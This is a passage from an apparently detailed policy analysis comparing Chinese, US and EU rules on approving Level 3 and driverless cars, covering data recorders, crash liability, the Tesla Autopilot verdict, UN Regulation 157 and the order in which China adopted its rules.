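**Other regulators** can't rely on Article 100, which names only the traffic police as recipients. The industry ministry and the market regulator can get data in other ways, such as through the pilot's data platforms and product inspections. The August 2026 enforcement campaign also checks whether makers fully retain the logs needed for investigations, according to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register.

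Under Article 11 of the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion, a court can order makers, sellers, operators and others who control the data to hand over "true and complete" event records, but only if it needs the records to determine the cause of a crash. This applies to both assisted and automated driving.

The draft's chapter on automated cars gives owners and victims no direct right to the recorder's data. An owner who still has the car could hire an expert to read the recorder. The recorder draft requires makers either to use a common port and protocol or to provide a method that third parties can use independently, with a public manual. Owners can also ask for their own personal information under the Personal Information Protection Law, though data about a nearby lorry may not count as personal information.

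A cyclist hit by the car doesn't have the vehicle, so they depend on the police or a court to get its data. Under Article 87, the police must give the parties a copy of any expert report on the vehicle. Anyone who disputes the report has three days to request another examination. That is very little time for someone in hospital, especially since the report may not include the raw data.

### Privacy and export

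A recorder that is useful after a crash also stores sensitive information, including where the car was, whether the user was fit to drive and what the cameras filmed outside. Article 100 therefore requires manufacturers to follow the laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity. Article 107 requires the police to keep personal and business secrets confidential.

A recommended standard, GB/T 44464-2024, already provides for tests of how well companies anonymise personal data, according to SESEC's *China Releases General Requirements for Vehicle Data*. In October 2026 the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard to replace it, which would take effect in July 2028. Anonymisation must not destroy evidence. Investigators lose little if a pedestrian's face is blurred, but the image would be useless to them if the pedestrian were deleted.

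Foreign carmakers face an additional restriction on exporting data that engineers at headquarters may need to examine a crash in China. Eight ministries issued guidelines on exporting vehicle data in February 2026, according to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion organisation. The earlier consultation draft, 交通运输部's *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), counted even a foreign office looking up data on a Chinese server as an export.

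That draft required a government security assessment before a company exported any "important data", meaning information that could affect national security or the public interest. It also required one for exporting personal information about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. A file on one crash would cover far fewer people, but it could still need an assessment if its images or location data counted as important. A foreign carmaker may therefore find it easier to analyse the crash in China.

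### Whether the record can be trusted

The strongest reason to distrust a car's record is that the maker designs the system, chooses much of what it records and may later be the defendant. After the Tongling crash, the public account came largely from a log Xiaomi released. The Level 3 pilot has only 49 known cars, so it has given courts little opportunity to consider a disputed log of this kind.

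Police can take the data directly from the car without asking the maker for a selection, which partly answers the concern. But the data still describe the road as the system perceived it, including its best estimate of each object's type. If the system misclassified the lorry as an overhead sign, the log might list a sign. An outside image could expose the mistake, so the possible delay in the image requirement matters.

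A maker could also withhold data that would help the other side. In a dispute about a traffic violation, this would often hurt the maker, because Article 97 requires the maker to prove that the violation was unrelated to the automated function. In a civil case, if a party refuses without good reason to produce a record it holds, Chinese evidence rules let a court accept the other side's account of what the record contains. This rule helps only if the court knows the record exists.

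The recorder draft requires the system to protect data from being changed, deleted or forged, and to detect and log any breach. These protections should stop an owner from editing a file after a crash, but they are weaker against a maker that controls the recorder's software, especially if the only remaining copy is on the maker's server. The draft's procedure for reading the data includes a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. The checksum only shows that the transfer was complete, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one.

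The log would be much better protected if the car signed it digitally at the time of the crash and immediately sent a copy to an independent body. Investigators can also compare the log with the crash recorder, roadside cameras and any live data, so anyone who wanted to change the time of the release would have to make several records match.

In December 2021, Changan and a test centre tested an early version of the recorder in Chongqing by triggering events and reading the results. Most of the data were accurate enough. They didn't check the capacity for short entries or locked records, so the trial gave little evidence about what happens when the memory is full.

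The recorder draft sets a minimum capacity instead of a number of days, so how long data last depends on how people use the car. A commuter who makes two automated trips a day, each creating four short entries, fills 2,500 entries in about ten months. A robotaxi that drives itself for 16 hours a day and records continuously could overwrite its morning journeys by the evening.

This matters most for violations and minor collisions that nobody investigates straight away. If a camera caught the car crossing a solid line, the short entries would probably still show whether the system was on, but the detailed data explaining why it crossed may be gone. Article 100 of the draft traffic law doesn't set a retention period either. The State Council or the police ministry could set one at least as long as the time allowed for challenging a traffic ticket. After a serious crash, the police can already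 detain the car, and they should do so before anyone drives it again or updates its software.

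## How the United States and the European Union arrange the same steps

A carmaker in the United States can sell a Level 3 car without getting federal approval first. In the European Union, it must get the model approved before selling it. China also requires this approval. European approval lets private buyers use the car, while China's conditional access is limited to company fleets on named roads.

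### Self-certification in the United States

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and later buys some cars to test whether they comply. If a car fails, the maker has to recall the model and may face a fine.

The federal standards cover brakes, lights, airbags and similar equipment. None sets a minimum for how well an automated system drives. No federal safety rule for such systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A Level 3 car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard even if its system drives badly. The maker doesn't have to submit a safety case, and no federal official tests the system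 before the public uses it.

Cars without manual controls face more obstacles because the drafters of several standards assumed a human would be driving. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per maker from the standards each year. In September 2025, it announced three rulemakings to adapt them.

Congress has been working on a federal law since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate didn't pass its own bill. A House subcommittee approved a new bill with the same name in February 2026. It would require makers to prepare a safety case, raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and restrict the states' power to set their own performance rules for automated systems. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026.

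### State permits

States regulate driving and registration, so any permission to use an automated car on the road comes from them.

California has three permits for automated cars, covering testing with a safety driver, testing without a safety driver, and deployment, which can include sales to the public. To get a deployment permit, a company must state the system's operating conditions, certify that the car can follow California traffic law within them, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Robotaxi companies need separate permission to charge passengers. These steps resemble those in Shanghai and Shenzhen, but California relies more on what the company certifies.

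The state can also withdraw a permit. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. China's new standard makes moving to the roadside the aim of a Level 3 car's minimal-risk manoeuvre, but the crash shows that this is dangerous if the system hasn't identified what it has hit.

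Texas was much more permissive. For years it required no permit if the car met federal standards, could obey traffic law, and had insurance and a recording device. Since May 2026, companies that run driverless vehicles commercially have needed state authorisation, which they get largely by declaring that they meet the conditions. The requirement doesn't apply to private Level 3 cars.

California and Texas also treat traffic violations differently. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" if its system breaks a traffic rule. The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer must forward it to the department that issues the permits. Article 97 of China's draft traffic law similarly makes the manufacturer answer to the police. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. For a private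 car, that could be the customer, who can't change how the system drives.

### Crash reports and recalls

Since June 2021, a federal order has required makers and operators to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 or higher system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash still meets this condition if the system switches off one second before impact. This rule is much better than the one for video in China's pilot guide, which lets the evidence end when the system releases control.

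NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed, and they can leave out a minor crash of an automated car if the property damage is under $1,000. These changes reduce paperwork, but the towing change also removes some fairly violent crashes from the Level 2 data.

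Unlike the Chinese authorities, NHTSA publishes the reports, although companies can ask it to withhold their descriptions of what happened. The reports don't include the distance each fleet has driven, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its distances. Its researchers calculated in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The researchers work for the company, but outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal data.

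The reports are useful only if companies file them honestly. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

No US federal rule requires a driving data recorder like China's. California requires automated cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and to keep it for three years. Cars in other states may have an ordinary crash recorder, and under a 2015 federal law its data belong to the car's owner or lessee.

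If NHTSA finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, it can order a recall even if the car meets every standard. The maker may be able to carry out the recall with a software update. But NHTSA usually has to wait for evidence from the road. It opened a formal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in August 2021. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It then began a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

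### Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, people injured in crashes involving driving automation often have to sue the carmaker to establish its responsibility. The most important verdict so far concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

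In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and don't have to match the victim's loss.

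McGee was legally the driver because Autopilot is Level 2, but the verdict shows that a maker can still be partly responsible for how it designs and sells such a system. China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in its 2026 opinion, though a Chinese court would be very unlikely to award anything close to $200 million on top of the victims' losses.

The case also shows why victims need access to data. Tesla said before the trial that it couldn't find some of the crash data, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer, The Washington Post reported in 2025.

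A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share, the total would fall to about $170 million. Business groups also objected that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The appeal was pending in July and does not appear to have been decided since.

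The business groups have a point that one jury's view of a safe design gives engineers little guidance, because the next jury may disagree. This is a drawback of leaving safety requirements to lawsuits. If a federal standard had set minimum requirements for monitoring drivers, Tesla would have known them before it sold the car, and the jury could have compared the car's design with them.

The strongest argument for the American approach is that companies can put new systems on the road quickly and everyone can learn from the results. A regulator that has never seen a technology in wide use may write the wrong requirements. The Autopilot investigation shows the approach's main weakness. People died over several years before the maker changed a system that no official had approved.

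### What happened to Mercedes's Level 3 system

Mercedes-Benz sold the same Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, under both the American and European approaches. Sales began in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023, where drivers could use it in California and Nevada. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* calls it the only Level 3 system certified for US drivers. Its maximum speed was 95 km/h in Germany and 60 km/h in the United States, where Mercedes was waiting for further regulatory approval, according to Carscoops.

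Mercedes "temporarily scrapped" the system in January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The company told WardsAuto that the updated S-Class would have an advanced Level 2 system in the US. It was also working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a driverless S-Class taxi in Abu Dhabi.

TechSpot attributes the pause to high costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Regulation was only part of the problem, because European rules had allowed approval for up to 130 km/h since January 2023 and Drive Pilot never went above 95 km/h. A system that works only at moderate speeds on certain motorways, in good conditions, may not save its owner enough time to be worth paying for. Chinese makers could have the same problem if the ministry opens Level 3 to private buyers on terms as narrow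 as the pilot's.

### European type approval and UN Regulation 157

A company that wants to sell a car in the EU asks a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, to approve the vehicle type. An accredited technical service tests the vehicle and examines the documents. Approval in one member state is valid in all of them.

The main technical rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping systems. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. The car may drive itself only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

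Regulation 157 is more precise than China's published rules about the handover. If a user doesn't respond to a takeover request, the sequence is:

1. The system keeps driving, and screens that the user was watching for entertainment switch off at once.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the user can feel, such as vibration.
3. No earlier than ten seconds after the request, the system starts its minimal-risk manoeuvre. It can start sooner only after a severe failure.
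4. The car normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared until it stops.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the first ten seconds. It can travel much farther if the user falls asleep. The system checks the user much as the Chinese standard requires, with at least two indicators every 30 seconds, but when it can no longer confirm that the user is available, it can warn them for up to 15 seconds before it sends the request. In the slowest permitted case, the system would drive for 55 seconds after the user fell asleep and then brake, covering about 2.1 km in total.

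The ten-second minimum roughly matches the time Luo and Dong think a relaxed person may need to regain full control. It doesn't guarantee ten seconds in every emergency. If a load falls off a lorry 50 metres ahead, the system has to brake or steer by itself because a takeover request would be useless.

The regulation also prevents some of the disputes that could arise under China's draft traffic law. Braking can switch the system off only if the user is holding the wheel. If the user presses the brake firmly with their hands off the wheel, the system only issues a takeover request. The system also can't switch itself off before a crash if it has started an emergency manoeuvre. It must continue the manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver has deactivated the system.

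Under Regulation 157, the driving data recorder must be working before the system can switch on. It stores when the system switched on or off, when it sent a takeover request and when it began an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre. It also stores the reason for a deactivation, such as steering or braking by the driver. The Chinese recorder draft did not require that reason to be stored. The times are still in whole seconds, so the same uncertainty remains about events just before a crash.

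### Driverless vehicles under EU Regulation 2022/1426

The European Union regulates Level 4 vehicles separately, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation originally covered three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking in predefined facilities. The maker must have a safety management system and document why the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a human-driven vehicle doing similar work.

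A vehicle that can be driven by either a human or the system may switch between them only when stationary. This eliminates the handover problem, but it would make a Level 3 motorway car almost useless.

In practice the main limit is the number of vehicles. A maker can register no more than 1,500 of a type in the EU each year, because the approval relies on exemptions for small series. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift this limit in March 2026, starting with automated parking at up to 30 km/h. The limit serves a similar purpose to the small fleets in China's pilot, but 1,500 vehicles a year can produce far more evidence than Changan's fleet of 46.

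EU approval covers the vehicle, but member states decide how it may operate in traffic. An approved robotaxi may therefore need a permit from the country where it operates, and someone using a Level 3 system may face different rules on looking away from the road after crossing a border.

### The UN rules of 2026 and China's part in them

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted two instruments that cover Level 3 and above. The technical requirements are similar, but the legal effects are very different:

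- UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval under a 1958 agreement, including EU members and Japan. Once it is in force, a country that applies it must generally recognise approvals granted by the others.
- Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including China and the United States. It is a model for national rules. A country that votes for it must begin its own procedure for considering adoption, but doesn't have to adopt it.

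Regulation 185 can't enter into force before late January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, it won't enter into force at all. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) incorrectly reported that it would do so in about a month.

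Regulation 157 sets exact limits for one kind of system on one kind of road. The new instruments cover many more systems and roads, so they rely on audits of the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale. Japan's representative said the instruments depend more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Under the draft, authorities that doubt the evidence can ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

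This makes sense for technology that changes quickly, because a fixed test for lane keeping reveals little about how a robotaxi handles a junction. It also gives the authority's engineers much more to judge. A weak authority could accept a safety case that a strong one would reject, and other countries would then have to recognise the approval.

China played an important part in the drafting. It held a vice-chair in the UN working party and co-chaired a group working on the requirements, according to its industry ministry, cited in Yicai Global's *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars*. Drafters also met in Shanghai in February 2026 to settle technical questions. China's posts show that it had access and influence, but it shared the leadership with other countries, and the posts don't show which provisions came from China.

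According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said in January 2026 that China had in turn based its own mandatory rule on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. That is why the Chinese safety standard has the same main elements, such as the safety case and the comparison with a careful human driver. The shared basis doesn't make a Chinese approval valid in Europe, because China isn't a party to the 1958 agreement.

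The United States has so far done less with the global regulation. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked the public how the draft could relate to future domestic action but did not commit to adopting it. American automakers that want to sell in Europe will probably have to meet the new requirements anyway.

According to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register, China, the EU, the United States and four other countries proposed work in November 2026 on at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

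### Traffic law in Germany

German law settles several questions that China's draft leaves open. Since 2017, the Road Traffic Act has allowed a Level 3 user to turn away from the traffic as long as they remain alert enough to take over without delay. The user, who is still legally the driver, must take over if the system prompts them to or if it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended.

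The name has little effect on who pays a victim. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injury and damage that its operation causes, with a narrow exception for force majeure. The victim doesn't have to show that the keeper or driver was at fault or that the software failed, and can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. Strict liability for injuries is normally capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated function caused the harm. A driver is also liable unless they can show they weren't at fault.

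This avoids having to decide what "fault" means when nobody was driving, at least for people outside the car. It also works well for disputes about the handover, because the keeper's insurer pays the victim whether the human or the system was in control. But if two motor vehicles collide, their keepers may have to share the loss according to how much each contributed to it.

The driver is less well protected. Strict liability doesn't cover someone who was operating the vehicle, and German law treats the Level 3 user as the driver. A user hurt while the system was driving may therefore have to prove a defect or rely on separate accident insurance, as in China.

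Germany also requires the car to store the time and position when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The car's keeper must arrange for a victim to receive the data if the victim plausibly needs it for a claim. China's draft traffic law has neither a retention period nor this right for victims.

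German law is less clear on traffic violations. The user is the driver, but a fine generally requires intent or negligence, and someone who was lawfully looking away may have acted with neither. German law has no equivalent of China's draft Article 97, under which the ticket would go to the maker, so a violation the system committed might result in no fine for anyone. An authority that finds a systematic fault would have to act against the vehicle's approval instead.

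A 2021 German law requires Level 4 vehicles to have federal permission to operate, approval of their operating area from the relevant state authority, and a technical supervisor who can switch them off remotely. China similarly combines model approval, local roads and remote officers, but the German rules cover regular operation, not just a trial.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Once the keeper's insurer has paid, it may try to recover the money from the maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older cars generally remain under the 1985 directive, so courts will use both for many years.

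The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether the maker sells it separately or builds it into a car. As in China, a maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless. A supplier can also be liable if its component was defective, which is useful when a carmaker buys the whole driving system from another company.

Claimants still have to prove a defect, but the directive helps them do it. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

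This presumption could decide a case in which a neural network failed to recognise a person. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion has no similar presumption.

The directive also covers software updates, which Chinese product law doesn't clearly cover. A maker can't argue that the car was free of defects when first sold if the defect came from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Makers can still argue that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

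Presuming a defect could lead a court to rule wrongly against a maker, even one whose system drives better than most people, but makers have the logs and engineers needed to rebut the presumption.

### One Level 3 crash in three places

Suppose a Level 3 car is following a motorway queue at 50 km/h while its owner lawfully reads messages. The system fails to recognise a mechanic working on a broken-down van behind warning cones, and the car hits him without issuing a takeover request. The mechanic was not at fault, and his losses are $1 million, or roughly 7 million yuan. For China, assume that private owners can use such cars and that the draft traffic law is in force.

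**In China**, the mechanic is in the same position as the blameless cyclist. If compulsory insurance again pays 200,000 yuan, the car's side owes the remaining 6.8 million, and the owner has to pay whatever commercial insurance doesn't cover. Anyone who wants the maker to pay has to prove a defect.

**In the United States**, the mechanic may have no claim against the owner, who wasn't careless. Even if he does, California and Texas require drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance per injured person. His best claim is probably against the maker. He can get the logs and internal emails through discovery, the process for obtaining evidence from an opponent, and his lawyer may agree to work for a share of the award. He could receive the full $1 million and perhaps punitive damages if the jury finds a defect, but otherwise he could receive nothing after years of litigation.

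**In Germany**, the keeper's insurer owes the mechanic the full amount without proof of fault or a defect. The insurer can then pursue the maker, under the new directive if the car was put on the market after 9 December 2026, but the mechanic doesn't have to wait for the result.

If the system switches itself off one second before impact, the same insurer still pays the German mechanic. The American maker still has to report the crash because the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, and it can't avoid a defect claim just because the system was off at impact. In China, the car's side still owes the mechanic compensation, but the owner may have become the driver for the last second and could face questions about fault and any traffic violation. A European car that switched off this way would probably also breach Regulation 157, unless a severe failure had caused it.

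Germany has the best arrangement of the three for the injured person. It requires high insurance cover and doesn't make payment depend on a technical dispute. It is less effective at pressuring the maker, because the insurer may decide that suing isn't worth the cost and pass the loss on to everyone who buys insurance.

### Approval, evidence and their failures

The best argument for European type approval is that an outside body examines the system before the public is exposed to it, and manufacturers can still sell approved cars to ordinary buyers across the EU. Its main known failure is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which European authorities approved millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers and regulators in the United States exposed the fraud in 2015. The EU later tightened its approval rules, but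 the case shows why authorities need to test automated cars in unannounced situations and check how they behave after sale.

China's arrangement has the strongest limits on harm at the start, because the first cars are few and slow and a known company has to pay. Its main failure so far is that the authorities have published too little about the pilot for outsiders to learn much.

| | China | United States | EU, with Germany for traffic law |
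| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Ministry approves the model; Level 3 still limited to company fleets on named roads | No federal approval before sale; state rules range from permits to very few conditions | National authority approves the type for the whole EU; member states regulate its use |
| Proof of safety | Safety case, audit and tests, mandatory from July 2027 | Maker certifies compliance, but no federal standard covers automated driving | Tests and audit under Regulation 157; safety case under the new UN rules |
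| Records | Mandatory recorder standard; crash reports not published | Public crash reports; no federal driving data recorder | Mandatory recorder; German victims can obtain data for a claim |
| Responsibility | Draft law makes the maker answer for violations; car's side usually compensates a blameless pedestrian | Varies by state; victims often have to sue the maker | Keeper strictly liable; maker liable for defects |
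| Best defence | Limits the harm from early mistakes | Allows fast deployment and public learning | Outside check before sale to ordinary buyers |
| Main known failure | Little public evidence from the pilot | Deaths before Autopilot's recall | Approval of cars that cheated emissions tests |

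## Why China took the steps in this order

China approved its first two Level 3 models more than seven months before it issued a binding safety standard for them, and eight months before a bill on who is responsible for their violations reached the legislature. Europe had binding rules for Level 3 systems before Mercedes sold a car with one.

### The dated sequence

| Date | Step | Who took it |
| --- | --- | --- |
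| 2017 to April 2018 | Testing rules, first in Beijing and Shanghai, then for the whole country | City departments, then the industry, police and transport ministries |
| August 2022 and April 2025 | Ordinances take effect in Shenzhen and Beijing | City legislatures |
| 17 November 2023 | Notice opening the Level 3 and Level 4 pilot | Four ministries |
| 15 December 2025 | First Level 3 permits | Industry ministry |
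| 1 January 2026 | Driving data recorder standard takes effect | Market regulator and Standardization Administration |
| 30 July 2026 | Binding safety standard issued, to take effect on 1 July 2027 | Market regulator and Standardization Administration |
| 25 August 2026 | First reading of the draft traffic law, which had not passed by early December | State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee |

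The recorder standard is easy to misplace, because the authorities had issued it in August 2024, according to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register.

The pilot's conditions substituted for missing rules. There was no binding safety standard to apply, so the authorities agreed a test plan with each carmaker, capped speeds and required an operator to watch the road. There was also no national rule on who is liable for an automated car, so they required the company using the car to pay compensation first and carry insurance. They also monitor the cars, and 通信世界 argues that a carmaker's ability to keep sending back operating data will affect whether its conditional permit can become a longer one.

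These substitutes work only with a small number of cars driven by employees, so taking the steps in this order was reasonable for 49 cars. It would be hard to defend for tens of thousands, because officials can't agree on a separate test plan for each of hundreds of models, and a private owner has no employer to pay for their mistakes.

### Local trials as a deliberate experiment

One explanation is that China planned the order as an experiment, with local trials informing national law. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) uses its title phrase for policymaking that encourages local initiative but keeps final control at the top, and takes the reform of state enterprises after 1978 as its case. *Institutionalized trial and error* summarises the model. Local officials try something on a small scale because they have a pressing problem or a career to advance, often with the support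 of a patron higher up, and central leaders then turn the promising results into national policy.

If this explains the order for automated cars, we should expect that local rules came first, the ministries collected the results, and the national rules reflected those results.

Cities had testing rules before the national government did. The city of Beijing had rules in 2017, and Shanghai's drafting note dates its own to February 2018, two months before the national ones. In June 2019 the three ministries asked local governments how testing was going, and 21 provinces, cities and districts replied. The ministries began revising the national rules that November, visited test sites and considered 223 comments from 37 organisations, according to their drafting note on the revision. Companies wanted to test on motorways and to stop repeating the same tests in every city, and the revised rules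 addressed both requests.

The central government started the later steps. In *A Supplement to Heilmann’s “Experimentation Under Hierarchy”*, Tsai and Lin describe a pattern in which the central government issues a document permitting local governments to act, and they then act and report back. The 2023 pilot followed this pattern. Chongqing hosted the first Level 3 cars in December 2025, before its own ordinance on automated cars took effect on 1 November 2026.

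*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* goes further and argues that pressure from the top has turned experimenting from a choice into an obligation, based on two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment. That argument fits the Level 3 pilot less well, because carmakers and cities had to apply to take part.

The link between local trials and the draft traffic law is weaker. 法治日报 lists the draft's guiding aims as balancing safety with development, tackling specific problems, making life easier for the public and fitting in with other laws. The list doesn't include local trials, but this is weak evidence because most of the bill's 170 articles concern other traffic.

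The draft's content is better evidence. Shenzhen makes the driver, if there is one, pay for a crash, and Shanghai's Pudong district makes the company that owns a driverless car pay. The draft adopts neither as a national rule on compensation. Despite years of trials, it also doesn't settle how the car should hand control back to the driver.

Even deliberate policy experiments can give misleading results. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used a database of 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. They found that most experiments take place in favourable locations, that local politicians put in extra effort they can't repeat when the policy goes national, and that the central government doesn't fully allow for these effects when it interprets the results.

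The Level 3 pilot has both features. Each carmaker runs its cars in its home city, on roads that officials chose as low-risk, with trained operators on board and staff watching remotely. Suppose these operators miss one takeover request in 1,000 and ordinary owners would miss one in 100. Missed requests would then be ten times as common once the same system was sold to the public, and the ministry could not have foreseen the increase from the pilot's results.

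The ministries read too much into the absence of serious crashes in public road tests since April 2018 when they cited it in their drafting note as support for the testing requirements. The cars had driven just over 2 million km when the note was written. Driving that distance without a death doesn't rule out a rate of about 150 deaths per 100 million km, and every car had a driver ready to intervene.

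### Local or national law first

The fullest defence of starting with local law comes from Yu and colleagues, who wrote before Beijing passed its ordinance. They give four reasons why a national law on automated driving would have been premature:

- The technology was still immature, especially above Level 3.
- Legislators had few commercial operations or court cases to learn from. Ride-hailing companies, by contrast, had expanded aggressively before regulators wrote rules for them.
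- Lawyers still disagreed about basic questions, such as how to divide liability among makers, developers, operators and drivers.
- A national law would affect many others, including those on insurance, product quality and crime.

A city can also pass a law faster and correct it more easily. Yu and colleagues add that cities compete for companies, and recommend "relatively lenient" regulation to attract them.

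The article had funding from Baidu, for a project on liability for automated driving, and from Huawei, for a study of whether Level 3 cars could legally be sold to consumers. Both companies would benefit if cities competed to relax their rules, so the article's argument about that competition deserves more suspicion than its claim that court cases were scarce, which is much easier to check and was true.

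However, their argument is partly circular. They say legislators can't write a good law without commercial experience to draw on, but also that companies can't operate at scale because the law doesn't clearly allow it. Conditional access can resolve this because it produces some experience without opening every road.

Cities also can't use local law to test some of the most important questions. Yu and colleagues accept that most cities can't set vehicle standards or change compulsory insurance, because those powers belong to the central government. A city without Shenzhen's special powers could therefore learn a lot about running test fleets but little about selling Level 3 cars to private owners.

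Other Chinese scholars wanted national law sooner. Yu and colleagues cite some who favoured following Germany and others who would first revise the existing laws for Level 3 and below, then write a separate law for Levels 4 and 5. Yu and colleagues also report that more scholars favoured amending the Road Traffic Safety Law and related laws, and the State Council eventually did this.

The objection to waiting is that it left victims and carmakers uncertain. Yicai reports that local rules covered only limited areas and divided accident liability inconsistently, and that the lack of national law made companies more cautious. In a city with no ordinance, a victim's lawyer would have to argue from a statute written for human drivers.

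Victims still had some protection, because compulsory insurance and existing compensation rules covered them, and under the pilot they knew which company to claim from. The uncertainty was probably worse for makers. A company considering sales to private owners couldn't estimate how much it would have to pay for crashes or know who would answer for violations, and a buyer couldn't know either.

Zhang Li, the law scholar, defended restraint. He told Yicai that it is hard to know when a technology has matured, and that strict uniform rules made too early could burden developers. Zheng Fei made a similar point about insurers, who need crash data before they can set sensible premiums.

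Waiting for the traffic law did little harm while companies owned the few cars in use. It would do much more harm if the ministry let private buyers have Level 3 cars before the law passed, because many owners would then depend on rules that nobody had tested in court.

### Industrial policy

If China's main aim was to build an industry, we would expect permits to follow production targets and the government not to let unfinished laws delay the permits for long.

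段 and colleagues saw the 2023 pilot as further support for the goal of producing Level 3 cars at scale by 2025. The date of the first permits is consistent with that goal, since the industry ministry granted them 16 days before the end of 2025.

Local documents have the same emphasis. According to Beijing's note on its draft ordinance, the drafters started from the industry's needs and companies' difficulties, though they also wanted to put the experience of the city's demonstration zone into law. Shenzhen's note on its testing rules describes cars with nobody inside as a focus of competition between cities. By its count, Chinese cities had opened about 9,800 km of road to such cars by 2024 and issued more than 710 permits. Shenzhen's officials studied the rules in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and borrowed from them, so competition helped spread what other cities had learned.

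The pilot covered only two models and 49 known cars, far short of the target of production at scale. A ministry that cared only about that target would have approved more cars and let the public buy them.

Supporters of this explanation could reply that caution is good industrial policy too, because a fatal crash in the first month might have put buyers off for years. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation very hard to test, because it would then fit the dates whether the ministry moved quickly or slowly.

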